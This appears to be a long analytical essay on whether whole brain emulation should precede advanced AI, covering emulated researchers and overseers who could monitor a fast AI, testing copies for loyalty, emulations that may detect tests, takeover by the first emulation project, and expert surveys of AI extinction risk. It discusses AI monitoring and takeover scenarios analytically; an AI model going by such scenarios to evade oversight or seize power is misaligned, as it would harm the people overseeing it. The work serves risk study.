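Copying emulated researchers would enlarge the safety workforce as well as speed it up. A good researcher takes decades to raise and train, but with enough hardware, copies of an emulated one could be working on a thousand parts of a problem within a day. Anthropic has similarly argued that teams of AI researchers working in parallel could in principle compress months of human work. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one of their agents at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they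 paid human researchers.

More workers can't always replace more time, because some ideas build on earlier ones. Copies of the same person would also tend to overlook the same things. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw in a safety argument. Ten reviewers who err independently would all miss it about six times in a million, while ten copies who think exactly alike would all miss it 30% of the time. The copies' agreement might also make everyone else more confident in the argument.

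Bowkis and colleagues worry about this in AI researchers that share internal parameters and training data. They also worry that AI will make mistakes no human would make, which human reviewers may not know to look for. Emulations should be better in that respect, because their mistakes would be human ones.

A project could reduce the overlap by emulating people who think differently, but it might have few to choose from. Bostrom pointed out that if scanning is the bottleneck, the early population might consist of a vast number of copies of very few people.

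Diversity may not matter much when success is easy to measure. The variety of methods that Chen and colleagues' agents tried stayed roughly flat, with a slight decline, while their scores kept rising. A reliable test catches the errors that copies share. The control problem has no such test, so extra copies might add less to solving it than to building AI.

### Overseers who can keep up

Emulations might also be better than biological humans at supervising an AI. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would do nearly three years of thinking in a day, but an emulation running at the same speed could follow it step by step. Salamon expected emulations' speed and the ability to copy them to make later, less humanlike AI easier to monitor. With enough copies, one group could check the AI's plans while another searched its code and a third watched the first two.

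Bostrom agreed that this would make the AI transition less explosive. The first AI would not be the only fast digital mind, and its overseers would be closer to it in ability. But he did not give the point much weight, because the gap between AI and emulations "could still be wide".

An AI might combine all the available computing power into one integrated intellect whose ideas no number of emulations could follow. The overseers would then match the AI's speed but not the quality of its thinking. They would be most useful while the AI was near human level, so this mechanism works best if AI improves slowly from there. That period may still be important, because the overseers could use it to notice bad motives and stop the project.

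Emulations might try to close the rest of the gap by enhancing themselves. Salamon mentioned this possibility but warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. The project's researchers would then have to worry about a second kind of unfamiliar mind.

### Choosing people and getting them to cooperate

An emulation project could choose to copy exceptionally able people, which would give it the benefits of enhanced intelligence without editing anyone's brain. Bostrom thought emulation would help most in this case. Nesov's objection still limits the advantage, because a rival project could copy exceptionally able AI engineers.

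Choosing people to emulate for their character would favor safety, since a good researcher who refuses to build dangerous AI does not help those who are building it. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, wrote that it would be reassuring if the first emulations in wide use were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to humanity or the existing order. Psychologists already know something about people, so a project could plan in advance whom to emulate and what institutions to set up.

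It could also test candidates in ways impossible with biological people. Salamon imagined repeatedly starting an emulation from the same saved state, observing how it behaved in different situations, and fitting it into a carefully defined role. This would expose a promising candidate who took a bribe in one test out of a hundred before they did any harm.

Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might rule this out. It also might not work well. Bostrom doubted that anyone could predict how a person would behave in a radically alien situation, with superhuman abilities and a chance to rule the world. A test can imitate such a temptation, but an intelligent emulation may suspect it is being tested.

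Emulations might also cooperate more easily, since copies of one person start with the same values and memories and should have less to quarrel about. Salamon added that emulations might be more careful about the long term because they could live indefinitely, and might take the next radical technological change more seriously because they would already have lived through one. Because emulations would be much like people, governments could also work out rules for them before the technology arrived.

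These arguments apply best within one group. If two clans of emulations were loyal to different countries, each clan could be perfectly united and still race the other. Bostrom described a model of such a race in which every team decides how much to spend on safety, and the team with the best combination of ability and speed wins. If the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions builds the first AI, so each team ends up spending nothing on safety. Better cooperation within each team would not change that result.

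### How large a fall each mechanism could deliver

If the emulation step carries a 5% risk, a 5% fall in the risk of the AI transition makes the emulation-first path safer overall only if the AI-first risk is above about 51%. That threshold drops to about 21% for a 20% fall and about 9.5% for a 50% fall. The table gives rough, illustrative judgements of which mechanisms could produce falls of these sizes. None of these judgements comes from Salamon, Shulman or Bostrom.

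| Mechanism | A 5% fall | A 20% fall | A 50% fall | If several groups have emulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead multiplied by speed | Plausible | Plausible with a fair chance of a careful leader | Only if a careful leader is likely | Fails |
| More thinking per unit of computing | Plausible | Possible if safety needs fewer experiments | Unlikely | Survives |
| Many copies | Possible | Unlikely alone | Very unlikely alone | Helps both sides |
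| Smaller gap between overseers and AI | Plausible | Possible if AI improves slowly | Unlikely | Mostly survives |
| Choice of people | Plausible | Possible if most projects choose well | Only with a dominant group | Depends on the other groups |
| Easier coordination | Plausible | Possible with a singleton | Only with a singleton | Mostly fails |

The first row depends on two probabilities. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a careful group gets a long, undisturbed lead, and that such a lead would remove 80% of the AI risk. If emulations make no difference otherwise, the AI risk falls by 25% of 80%, or 20%. For it to fall by 50% with an equally useful lead, the chance of a careful leader would have to be 62.5%. Even if the lead removed all the risk, that chance would have to be 50%. Someone could fully accept Bostrom's 50,000-year example and still expect a fall of only 5% if they thought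 the chance of such a leader was one in sixteen.

If several groups have emulations at once, it is much harder to justify expecting a large fall in risk. No group has thousands of years to itself, and none can delay AI without relying on the others to do the same. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* describes a similar problem with present AI, where competition that doubles the pace of development halves the time researchers have to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next replaces it. Emulations that had to keep up with rivals might also have little time to study one AI before someone built a stronger one.

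Choosing good people also helps less, because a careful project does not make its rivals careful. If five groups are equally likely to build the first superintelligence, and one of them halves its own risk by choosing better people, the total risk falls by 10%. Four of the five would have to do the same for the total to fall by 40%.

The benefits that survive competition are fairly small, but they can add up. Overseers in every project can watch an AI at its own speed, and thinking is cheap relative to computing for everyone. If these two effects and a wider use of careful selection each removed 5% of the remaining risk, together they would reduce it by about 14%. If each removed 20%, the reduction would be about 49%, but all three would have to work well at the same time, in groups that were still racing each other.

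## The case that the emulation step is itself too dangerous

Emulations can improve AI safety only after humanity has survived their arrival. If the emulation-step risk (e) is as high as the AI-first risk (a), developing emulations first cannot be the safer order, however much they improve AI safety.

Someone who doubts that emulations would reduce the AI risk much can reject the emulation-first order without thinking that emulations are especially dangerous. If the AI risk without emulations (a) is 20% and emulations would halve the second-step risk (s) to 10%, the emulation-first order is safer only if the risk from the emulation step (e) is below 11.1%. That limit drops to 4.8% if emulations would cut the AI risk by only a fifth, and to 1.2% if they would cut it by 5%.

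### Copies that act as one organism

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered emulations that, unlike most people, would not object if their employer planned to delete them at the end of the day. He used "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Such a group could save a worker in a rested, focused state, start a copy whenever a short task came up, and delete it when the task was done. Shulman thought this might increase output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. To keep everyone loyal, it could test one copy exhaustively, duplicate it, and replace each duplicate before experience changed its values.

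Some people might already accept these terms. Shulman cited a survey that asked philosophers whether a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards survival, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. A soldier willing to die once for their country might be willing to do it many times if other copies could carry on with their life.

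Competition would then spread the trait. Employers would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of the hardware, and at that point a slightly more productive lineage could outbid all the others for computers to run on. A government could forbid this, but an economy of emulations might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon overpower one that did not. The country with superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagined a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its population. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace the lost copies on captured hardware.

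He concluded that superorganisms would come to predominate unless a singleton controlled the process. The same loyalty would make a singleton easier to create. A ruler could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with copies of one saved mind, perhaps with one officer for every resident. Dictators usually have to worry that their officers will lose faith or change sides, but this ruler could restore the officers from the saved copy every week. The result might be a permanent totalitarian state or a liberal democracy that nobody could overthrow, because the officers would enforce whatever constitution they were loyal to.

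Without a singleton, competition could cause the harm. If a change to the emulation software raises output but risks causing insanity or altering values, groups that refuse it may no longer be able to pay for their hardware. Everyone therefore adopts it, and then the next such change. Shulman thought this could eventually produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would consider worthless. If that population spread into space, its colonists might use nearly everything they found to expand faster, leaving little for lives worth living.

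Superorganisms therefore make a singleton with terrible values more likely and endless competition less likely, and Shulman did not estimate which effect is larger. His paper gives good reasons to take both dangers seriously, but it does not show that superorganisms would raise e overall. He even described how rival groups could police a treaty. Each group would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would report violations in short public messages and regularly return to a saved state, so they could not carry secrets home.

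The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he pointed out that biological evolution and human organisations enforce shared values mostly within a body or a firm, and much less across a species or a nation. Copies that adapt to different jobs grow apart, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. A group that keeps returning to one saved mind avoids this problem but loses much of its ability to innovate. Hanson thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He thought Shulman had shown, at most, that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than human ones.

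This seems a strong objection to the idea that markets would produce a superorganism the size of a civilisation. It is weaker against the possibility that a government deliberately builds a loyal police force, since a police force can work without much innovation. Hanson's alternative also leaves the emulations competing for hardware, so it does little to answer Shulman's worry about competition.

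### Smarter emulations with different values

Engineers would not need to understand a brain to improve it. They could make thousands of copies of an emulation with small random changes, test them all, keep the best performers and repeat. But some changes that raise an emulation's scores will probably also alter its motives, and nobody knows enough about brains to separate the two effects. If the tests measure only intelligence, they will not detect changes in its values. After enough rounds, the process could produce a superintelligence that began as a decent person but no longer cares about people.

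The danger depends partly on how quickly emulations are improved. If each generation has a long time to study the process before the next one is made, it may learn how to make changes without disturbing its values. The emulations could also stop while they were only slightly cleverer than people, and design a safe AI instead. Both plans need restraint from everyone who can improve emulations, which is easier to arrange under strict regulation or a monopoly than if anybody can download an emulation.

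Early volunteers may not be especially cautious. The first scans would probably destroy the brain and might well fail, so they would attract people who tolerate risk. Most random changes to a brain make it worse, so anyone who experimented on copies of themselves would have to accept creating and deleting many damaged minds. Projects could avoid selecting for risk tolerance by scanning the preserved brains of people who had already died, but emulations who experimented on their own copies would still have to accept creating and deleting damaged minds.

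The need for testing would also slow attempts to improve emulated minds. To learn whether a changed mind is better at hard problems, experimenters have to let it attempt some, which could take months or years of subjective time. Unmodified emulations running at the same speed could follow the experiment and might notice that something was wrong.

An emulation's values could also go wrong before anyone tries to improve it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the EA Forum, considers what happens if researchers cannot measure how some part of the brain works and train a machine-learning model to fill the gap. The emulation might behave just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge, because the artificial parts would learn differently from the ones they replaced. In Bostrom's terms this would be a distorted emulation, but its makers could easily mistake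 it for a high-fidelity one if their tests were short.

### Takeover by whoever is copied first

An emulation with ordinary human values might still be dangerous if it had far more power than anyone else. In the 2008 blog post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman described how the first successful project could pull ahead. The project might employ thousands of scientists and engineers. Once running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one, the project can copy its own staff as many times as the supply of hardware allows.

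Shulman gave a simple model of what follows. In letters chosen to avoid a clash with the risks above, let K be the research done so far, measured in researcher-years, H the amount of hardware, and f(K) the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

dK/dt = H × f(K)

More research makes emulations more efficient, so the same hardware can run more researchers. If f grows in proportion to K, then K doubles at regular intervals, and the interval is inversely proportional to H. For example, a project that doubles its research every year would double it about every five weeks with ten times the hardware. If the easy efficiency gains run out and f grows more slowly than K, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

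Shulman expected a government to give the emulation project a large share of the country's server farms, or to seize the technology and use the farms itself. Millions of copies of an emulation could then start work immediately. A private project that escaped notice might raise money by selling music and games online, or persuade a few billionaires to lend it server time.

All of this assumes that emulations become cheap soon after they first work. According to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, each early emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (Nvidia AI processors), cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times human speed. A million copies would therefore need at least ten billion H100s. No project would replace its engineers at that price, and rivals might catch up while a project was bringing the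 cost down.

The outcome depends a lot on which part of the technology is finished last, a question Sandberg (2010) described working on with Shulman in *Why early singularities are softer*. If hardware comes last, the first machine mind will need about the largest computer anyone can afford, and further copies will have to wait for more computers. If the last piece is an insight into how to build the mind, hardware will have kept improving in the meantime, and a huge number of copies can immediately follow the first success. Sandberg hoped that hardware would be the limit for emulation, but warned that neuroscience could hold the field back instead and lead to the same sudden jump.

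Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assumed that the first emulation would become superintelligent, and compared choosing whom to emulate to choosing a god. Their reasons for thinking superintelligence inevitable are weak. Perfect memory, fast processing and internet access would make someone very capable, but wouldn't necessarily improve the quality of their thinking. The choice of person could still matter enormously if the first group to emulate someone had a long lead.

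Feygin and her co-authors proposed a worldwide search for volunteers between 21 and 65. Researchers would exclude anyone with a conviction for violence or a diagnosis such as narcissistic personality disorder, and would live with the finalists for as long as the budget allowed to see how they behaved outside the application process. Ideally, the project would copy several AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them turned out badly. It would bar its own staff, who might feel pressure to volunteer and whose colleagues could not judge them objectively. The project in Shulman's scenario has the opposite incentive, because it would profit most from copying its own engineers.

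### Conflict and stolen computers

A group that lost the race to build emulations might try to catch up by theft. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argued that much of the risk depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulations need processor time roughly as people need food and land. Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can protect that time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if thieves can easily take it.

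Theft might escalate, because an attacker who captured a data centre could fill it with copies of their best hackers, who would then help to capture the next one. A small advantage in hacking could become a large advantage in population within days. States that expected this would have a reason to attack first, and they might not limit themselves to hacking.

Whether it would be wise to publish the technology also depends on security. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that openness would make emulation safer if people can keep the computers secure, and perhaps more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They leaned towards the first possibility and tentatively recommended open research and free software. Openness would presumably help by preventing any one group from getting far ahead, but it would also give anyone who stole a computer the software needed to use it.

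They thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggested that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, which would mean starting with more emulations.

These recommendations conflict with some of the others. If many groups have emulations, a takeover is less likely, but it is harder to stop everyone from experimenting on their own minds, and no careful group has centuries of thinking time to spend on AI safety. A monopoly reverses all three effects. An opponent of the emulation-first order can fairly say that most ways of making the emulation step safer in one respect make it more dangerous in another or reduce the benefit that was supposed to justify it.

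War could also threaten emulations in a more ordinary way. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* discusses a suggestion in Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that emulations might all live in a few enormous cities, where a handful of large bombs could kill them all.

### Doubts about the supposed advantages

Supporters of emulation usually say that it would itself be safer than de novo AI, apart from any help with the later transition. Bostrom considered three advantages and had doubts about each. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what neuroscience could contribute to the field, repeats his list and agrees that flaws are easy to find.

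Bostrom found it plausible that people's knowledge of what human minds can and can't do would be an advantage with an unaltered emulation. But competition would soon lead people to alter emulations, and experience with ordinary people is a poor guide to how a brain will respond to changes meant to enhance it. Careful engineers might be able to design an AI to remain understandable as it improved, but an emulation would copy a brain that nobody designed to be easy to understand.

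Supporters also argue that emulations would have human motives. Bostrom replied that capturing those motives might require a very accurate copy, and that people can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel. Supporters answer that even a bad human has recognisable aims. An emulation is very unlikely to want to turn the world into paperclips or spend all its resources calculating digits of pi, which are standard examples of what a badly designed AI might do.

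The answer matters because it affects what counts as an existential catastrophe. In an endnote, Bostrom asked how much value would be lost if the desires of one random person, instead of all humanity, shaped the future. If a typical person with unlimited power would still want a world full of friendship, art and happy people, if only as company, then a takeover by such a person might lose well under half of the future's value, and would not be an existential catastrophe. If most people would become tyrants, or their idea of a good world would leave out nearly everything that matters, every such takeover would be one. For this reason alone, people who agree about the chance of a takeover could disagree about e by a factor of ten.

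The third supposed advantage is a slower takeoff. Emulations use computers less efficiently than AI could, so there might be less spare hardware when they arrive. They might also improve only in speed and numbers, while an AI could become better at thinking too. Bostrom still thought it unclear whether the takeoff would be slower. A slower takeoff would make several rival powers more likely to emerge, and he thought it very doubtful that this was desirable. In Shulman's terms, it lowers the risk of a bad singleton but raises the risk of ruinous competition.

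Bostrom accepted that emulation would give more warning. An AI project might succeed through an unexpected idea, whereas emulation needs scanning facilities, image-processing software and years of detailed work on neurons. In 2014 he was confident that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away. Governments would probably see it coming and have time to prepare the safeguards that Salamon had in mind. Shulman himself advised selecting, testing and cultivating benevolent early emulations, so that any superorganisms would grow from them.

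These replies are good reasons to expect a lower risk from a careful project in a world with time to prepare. They are much less reassuring about the period months later, when the technology has spread and people have started to modify the copies. Most of the failures described above would happen then.

### Which harms belong in the emulation-step risk

Many of these harms would be terrible but not existential catastrophes, so they would not count towards e. A harm that ends before the AI transition belongs in s, to the extent that it changes how well the survivors handle AI. The table sorts the main cases.

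| Outcome of the emulation step | Counts towards e? | Likely effect on s |
|---|---|---|
| War kills all humans and emulations | Yes | None, since nobody is left |
| War destroys the emulations but people recover | No | Raises it if the survivors are weaker or more hostile |
| Permanent totalitarian rule | Yes | None |
| Tyranny that collapses after some decades | No | Could raise or lower it |
| Competition removes nearly everything of value for good | Yes | None |
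| Values have partly changed when AI arrives | No | Raises it, because the builders want worse things |
| A modified emulation becomes superintelligent and takes over | Yes, if most of the value is lost | None in that case |

This way of counting handles partly changed values poorly. A superintelligence that grew out of a human mind might keep some human values and lose others, and the future could then be far better than extinction but far worse than it might have been. A future with 45% of its potential value counts as a catastrophe, just as extinction does, while one with 55% doesn't count at all. Emulation seems more likely than de novo AI to lead to these middling outcomes, so a simple comparison of e with a may exaggerate its dangers or hide some of them. Because people are capable of malice, emulation may also be slightly more likely to lead to a future worse than extinction, which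 the count would treat as no worse.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of e. Shulman described mechanisms, Eckersley and Sandberg compared conditions, and Bostrom gave the formula without numbers. The EA Forum post comes closest. Its author thought that an emulated person would be dangerously powerful and cut off from humanity, but that the risk would probably be well worth taking, given the danger from AI. The author therefore judged e to be small compared with a, which they thought was very high.

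Without an estimate, one can only calculate how large each danger would have to be to make the two orders equally risky. In the example where a is 20%, e is 5% and s is 10%, a single kind of failure that made up all of e would need a probability of 11.1%. If the other dangers already add up to 5%, an additional independent one would need a probability of 6.4%. These thresholds are the same for a bad superorganism, a takeover by the first group, a runaway change in values or a war that kills everyone, because the result depends on the probability of failure, not its kind.

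Each of these involves several steps, though. Suppose there is a 25% chance that one group gains control of the world soon after emulations arrive. To add 6.4%, about a quarter of such takeovers would have to be permanent and lose most of the future's value. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, nearly two thirds would have to. The dangers can also accumulate. Superorganisms, takeover, changed values and war would together bring e to 11.1% if they were independent and each had a probability of only 2.9%. This cumulative argument is probably the best version of the case against emulation, since it doesn't depend on any one scenario being likely.

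Harms that humanity survives would have to be much more probable to make AI first the safer order. With e still at 5%, the average value of s can rise to 15.8% before AI first becomes safer. The next table shows how probable a recoverable harm would have to be, among futures in which humanity survives the emulation step, to raise the average that far, for several values of s after the harm. If the harm does not happen, s stays at 10%. All these figures are illustrative.

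| Second-step risk after the harm | Probability of the harm that makes the two orders equal |
|---|---|
| 20% | 58% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 100% | 6.4% |

In the first row, the harm only cancels the benefit of having emulations, and it would have to happen more often than not for the case to hold. In the last row, the harm makes failure at the AI transition certain, so it is as bad as an existential catastrophe and has the same threshold. A war that left rival states racing to build AI might belong between them. A tyranny is harder to place, because a ruler who suppressed every competing project would at least not need to hurry.

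## Bostrom's view that only pessimists about AI should prefer emulation first

For Bostrom, whether emulation should come before AI depends mainly on the danger from AI, which many people have estimated, unlike the danger from emulation. In 2014 he thought emulations would probably lower the risk of the AI transition, but creating them would add its own risk, and he found it very unclear which path was safer overall. He concluded that emulation first should seem attractive only to someone "quite pessimistic" about whether biological humans could manage the AI transition.

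Bostrom asked readers to allow that human nature or civilisation might have improved by the time AI arrives. The AI-first risk (a) is therefore the risk at that date, which could be lower than if superintelligence arrived tomorrow. In 2014 it was easy to imagine decades of improvement, but someone who expects superintelligence within a few years can't count on much of it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returned to when superintelligence should be built, but he considered only the interests of people who are already alive. He left for later work the perspective that includes all future generations, where existential risk matters most. The paper therefore doesn't revise his view on whether emulation should come first.

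### How much pessimism is enough

Pessimists need less help from emulations because the fraction by which emulations must cut the AI risk equals the odds of failure at the emulation step divided by the odds of failure if AI comes first. Dividing the emulation-step odds by the cut one expects gives the lowest AI-first odds at which emulation first is safer. If the emulation-step risk (e) is 5% and emulations would cut the AI risk by a fifth, the AI-first odds must be at least 1/19 divided by 1/5, or 5/19, so the AI-first risk (a) must be at least about 21%.

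The table gives this threshold for other illustrative values.

| Expected fall in AI risk | e = 1% | e = 5% | e = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 51% | 69% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 34% | 53% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 21% | 36% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 18% |

"Quite pessimistic" could mean almost anything in this range. If e is 1% and emulations would cut the AI risk by a fifth, a 5% chance of AI catastrophe is enough to favour emulation first, and few people in the field would call that pessimistic. If e is 10% and the cut is a tenth, the chance has to be above 50%. Bostrom is therefore right that only pessimists should prefer emulation first if creating emulations carries a risk of at least several per cent, or if they would reduce the AI risk only modestly. He didn't put a number on either, but his doubts about the supposed advantages of emulation suggest that he didn't think e was negligible.

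### What AI researchers expect

The largest source of estimates is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full results in 2025, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues still treated it as the most recent large expert survey early in 2026, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

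The survey included several versions of the question about catastrophe. One group of 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. A second group answered the same question for the next 100 years, and its median was also 5%. A third group of 661 considered only catastrophes that result from people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, although this narrower event should be less likely. Differences of five percentage points may reflect the wording of the questions more than the researchers' beliefs.

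Another question comes closer to a. Grace and colleagues asked 2,704 respondents to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

The estimates behind these averages vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the 1,321 researchers' answers with those of 241 AI models. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%, compared with 3.5% to 15.8% for the models. The models' answers are not equivalent to those of 241 extra experts. Kauk thought they probably reflected a kind of average of what people had written, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys,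 experts or forecasters.

The median researcher doesn't seem to have become more worried as AI improved. The median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, while the date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Older surveys are hard to compare with these. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from around the time of Bostrom's book in which experts gave about a one in three chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome, but a bad outcome need not be an existential catastrophe.

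AI has progressed a lot since October 2023, and nobody has published a repeat of the survey on the same scale. The 5% figure could well be out of date, and either too high or too low.

### What forecasters and prominent individuals expect

Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, have tended to be much less worried. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to work out why. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

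The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025. Their forecasting records therefore give no clear reason to trust the sceptics more. Even if one group had done better, its accuracy on short-term questions might not carry over to forecasts for the end of the century.

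Other forecasters are much closer to the worried group. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three quarters of the 421 people who took a 2025 survey by AI Digest thought human-level AI had more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, so they were probably more interested in AI risk than the average researcher.

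Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard University. Its main question came from Grace and colleagues, with a small addition. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean.

Several prominent people in AI have also given figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior people at AI companies are generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives estimates of 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon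 Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose figure was for things going "really, really badly".

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists some higher estimates. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives 20%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano 46%, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, 50%. Dan Hendrycks, another safety researcher, gives more than 80%, Yudkowsky more than 95%, and Yampolskiy 99.9%. The list doesn't show how common such views are, since people with striking estimates are more likely to be included.

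### Why few of these numbers can be used directly

Comparing the two orders requires an estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe if superintelligence arrives before any emulations exist. None of these people estimated exactly that.

Some of them estimated only the risk of extinction, which leaves out permanent tyranny and other ways to lose most of the future's value, so their a should be higher than the figure they gave. Estimates of disempowerment could instead be too high. If humans lost control to machines that went on to create a wonderful future, someone might count this as disempowerment but not as an existential catastrophe.

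Hinton's answers to two different questions could support opposite orders for the transitions. His usual figure for extinction is 10% to 20%, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%. That number comes from an interview in which he was asked whether he was optimistic that humanity would find a good way forward, and he replied that he was "kind of 50-50". If e is 5%, emulations would have to cut the AI risk by 47% to justify going first when a is 10%, but by only 5.3% when a is 50%.

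The period an estimate covers also matters. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the researchers' survey points out that a 5% risk over the next century means a risk of at least 5% over all time. Hubinger's figure covers only ten years, so his estimate for the whole AI transition may be well above 10%.

The largest correction is often for the chance that superintelligence never arrives. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI and a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives, and thinks all the risk comes from superintelligence. Then

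a = 5% / 50% = 10%

because the whole 5% has to come from the half of futures in which it arrives. With e at 5%, this reduces the required fall from 100% to 47%. A respondent who seemed to need emulations to make AI perfectly safe now needs them to remove a little under half of the risk.

If one of the five percentage points came from terrorists using weaker AI to make a pathogen, only four would come from the superintelligence transition, and a would be 8%. If the estimate covers a limited period, the chance that superintelligence arrives has to cover the same period.

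The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster on its panel both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The term meant an AI that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Such a system might not be superintelligent, but 80% is a reasonable starting point for the chance of arrival. Dividing an overall risk of 5% by 80% gives an a of 6.25%.

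The researchers' answers are a reason not to trust these conversions too far. If all the risk comes through human-level AI, assuming that it arrives should raise the estimate. But the mean was 9% when Grace and colleagues told people to assume this, and 16.2% when they didn't. Perhaps some respondents were thinking of dangers from weaker AI, or perhaps dividing 100% among five outcomes led them to give smaller numbers to the extreme ones. The conversion works for one person with consistent beliefs, but it may not give the answer a group would have given to a better question.

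Even the conditional question is about human-level AI rather than superintelligence. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within 30 years of reaching human level. If all the risk came from those cases, a 5% risk given human-level AI would become 8.3% given superintelligence. The true adjustment is probably smaller, because the question about outcomes had no 30-year limit.

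Christiano's most recent statement, from September 2026, has a different condition. He wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment", which assumes that alignment research falls short. An estimate of a would also have to include futures in which researchers make enough progress in time, so his statement is compatible with a value of a well below 100%.

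### Which order each estimate supports

The next table gives the required fall for each estimate. For groups whose question didn't assume that advanced AI arrives, the table uses the stated risk divided by the 80% chance of arrival. Individuals' figures are not adjusted, because it isn't always clear what they were estimating, but "over 10%" is treated as 10%. For illustration, the last column assumes that emulations would cut the AI risk by a fifth, as in the earlier example of a careful leader.

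| Respondents | Stated risk | a | Required fall, e = 1% | Required fall, e = 5% | Safer order if AI risk falls by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 22-person project | 0.12% | 0.15% | Impossible | Impossible | AI first |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.48% | Impossible | Impossible | AI first |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% | 3.8% | 26% | Impossible | AI first |
| AI researchers, human-level AI assumed (median) | 5% | 5% | 19% | 100% | Depends on e |
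| AI researchers, general question (median) | 5% | 6.3% | 15% | 79% | Depends on e |
| Hubinger, and the lower end for three quarters of AI Digest's forecasters | Over 10% | 10% | 9.1% | 47% | Depends on e |
| AI researchers, loss of control (median) | 10% | 12.5% | 7.1% | 37% | Depends on e |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | 10% to 20% | 4.0% to 9.1% | 21% to 47% | Depends on e |
| Bengio | 20% | 20% | 4.0% | 21% | Depends on e |
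| AI researchers, general question (mean) | 16.2% | 20.3% | 4.0% | 21% | Depends on e |
| Amodei | 25% | 25% | 3.0% | 16% | Emulation first |
| Worried group in the 22-person project | 20% | 25% | 3.0% | 16% | Emulation first |
| Christiano | 46% | 46% | 1.2% | 6.2% | Emulation first |
| Karnofsky | 50% | 50% | 1.0% | 5.3% | Emulation first |
| Hendrycks | Over 80% | 80% | 0.3% | 1.3% | Emulation first |
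| Yudkowsky | Over 95% | 95% | 0.05% | 0.3% | Emulation first |
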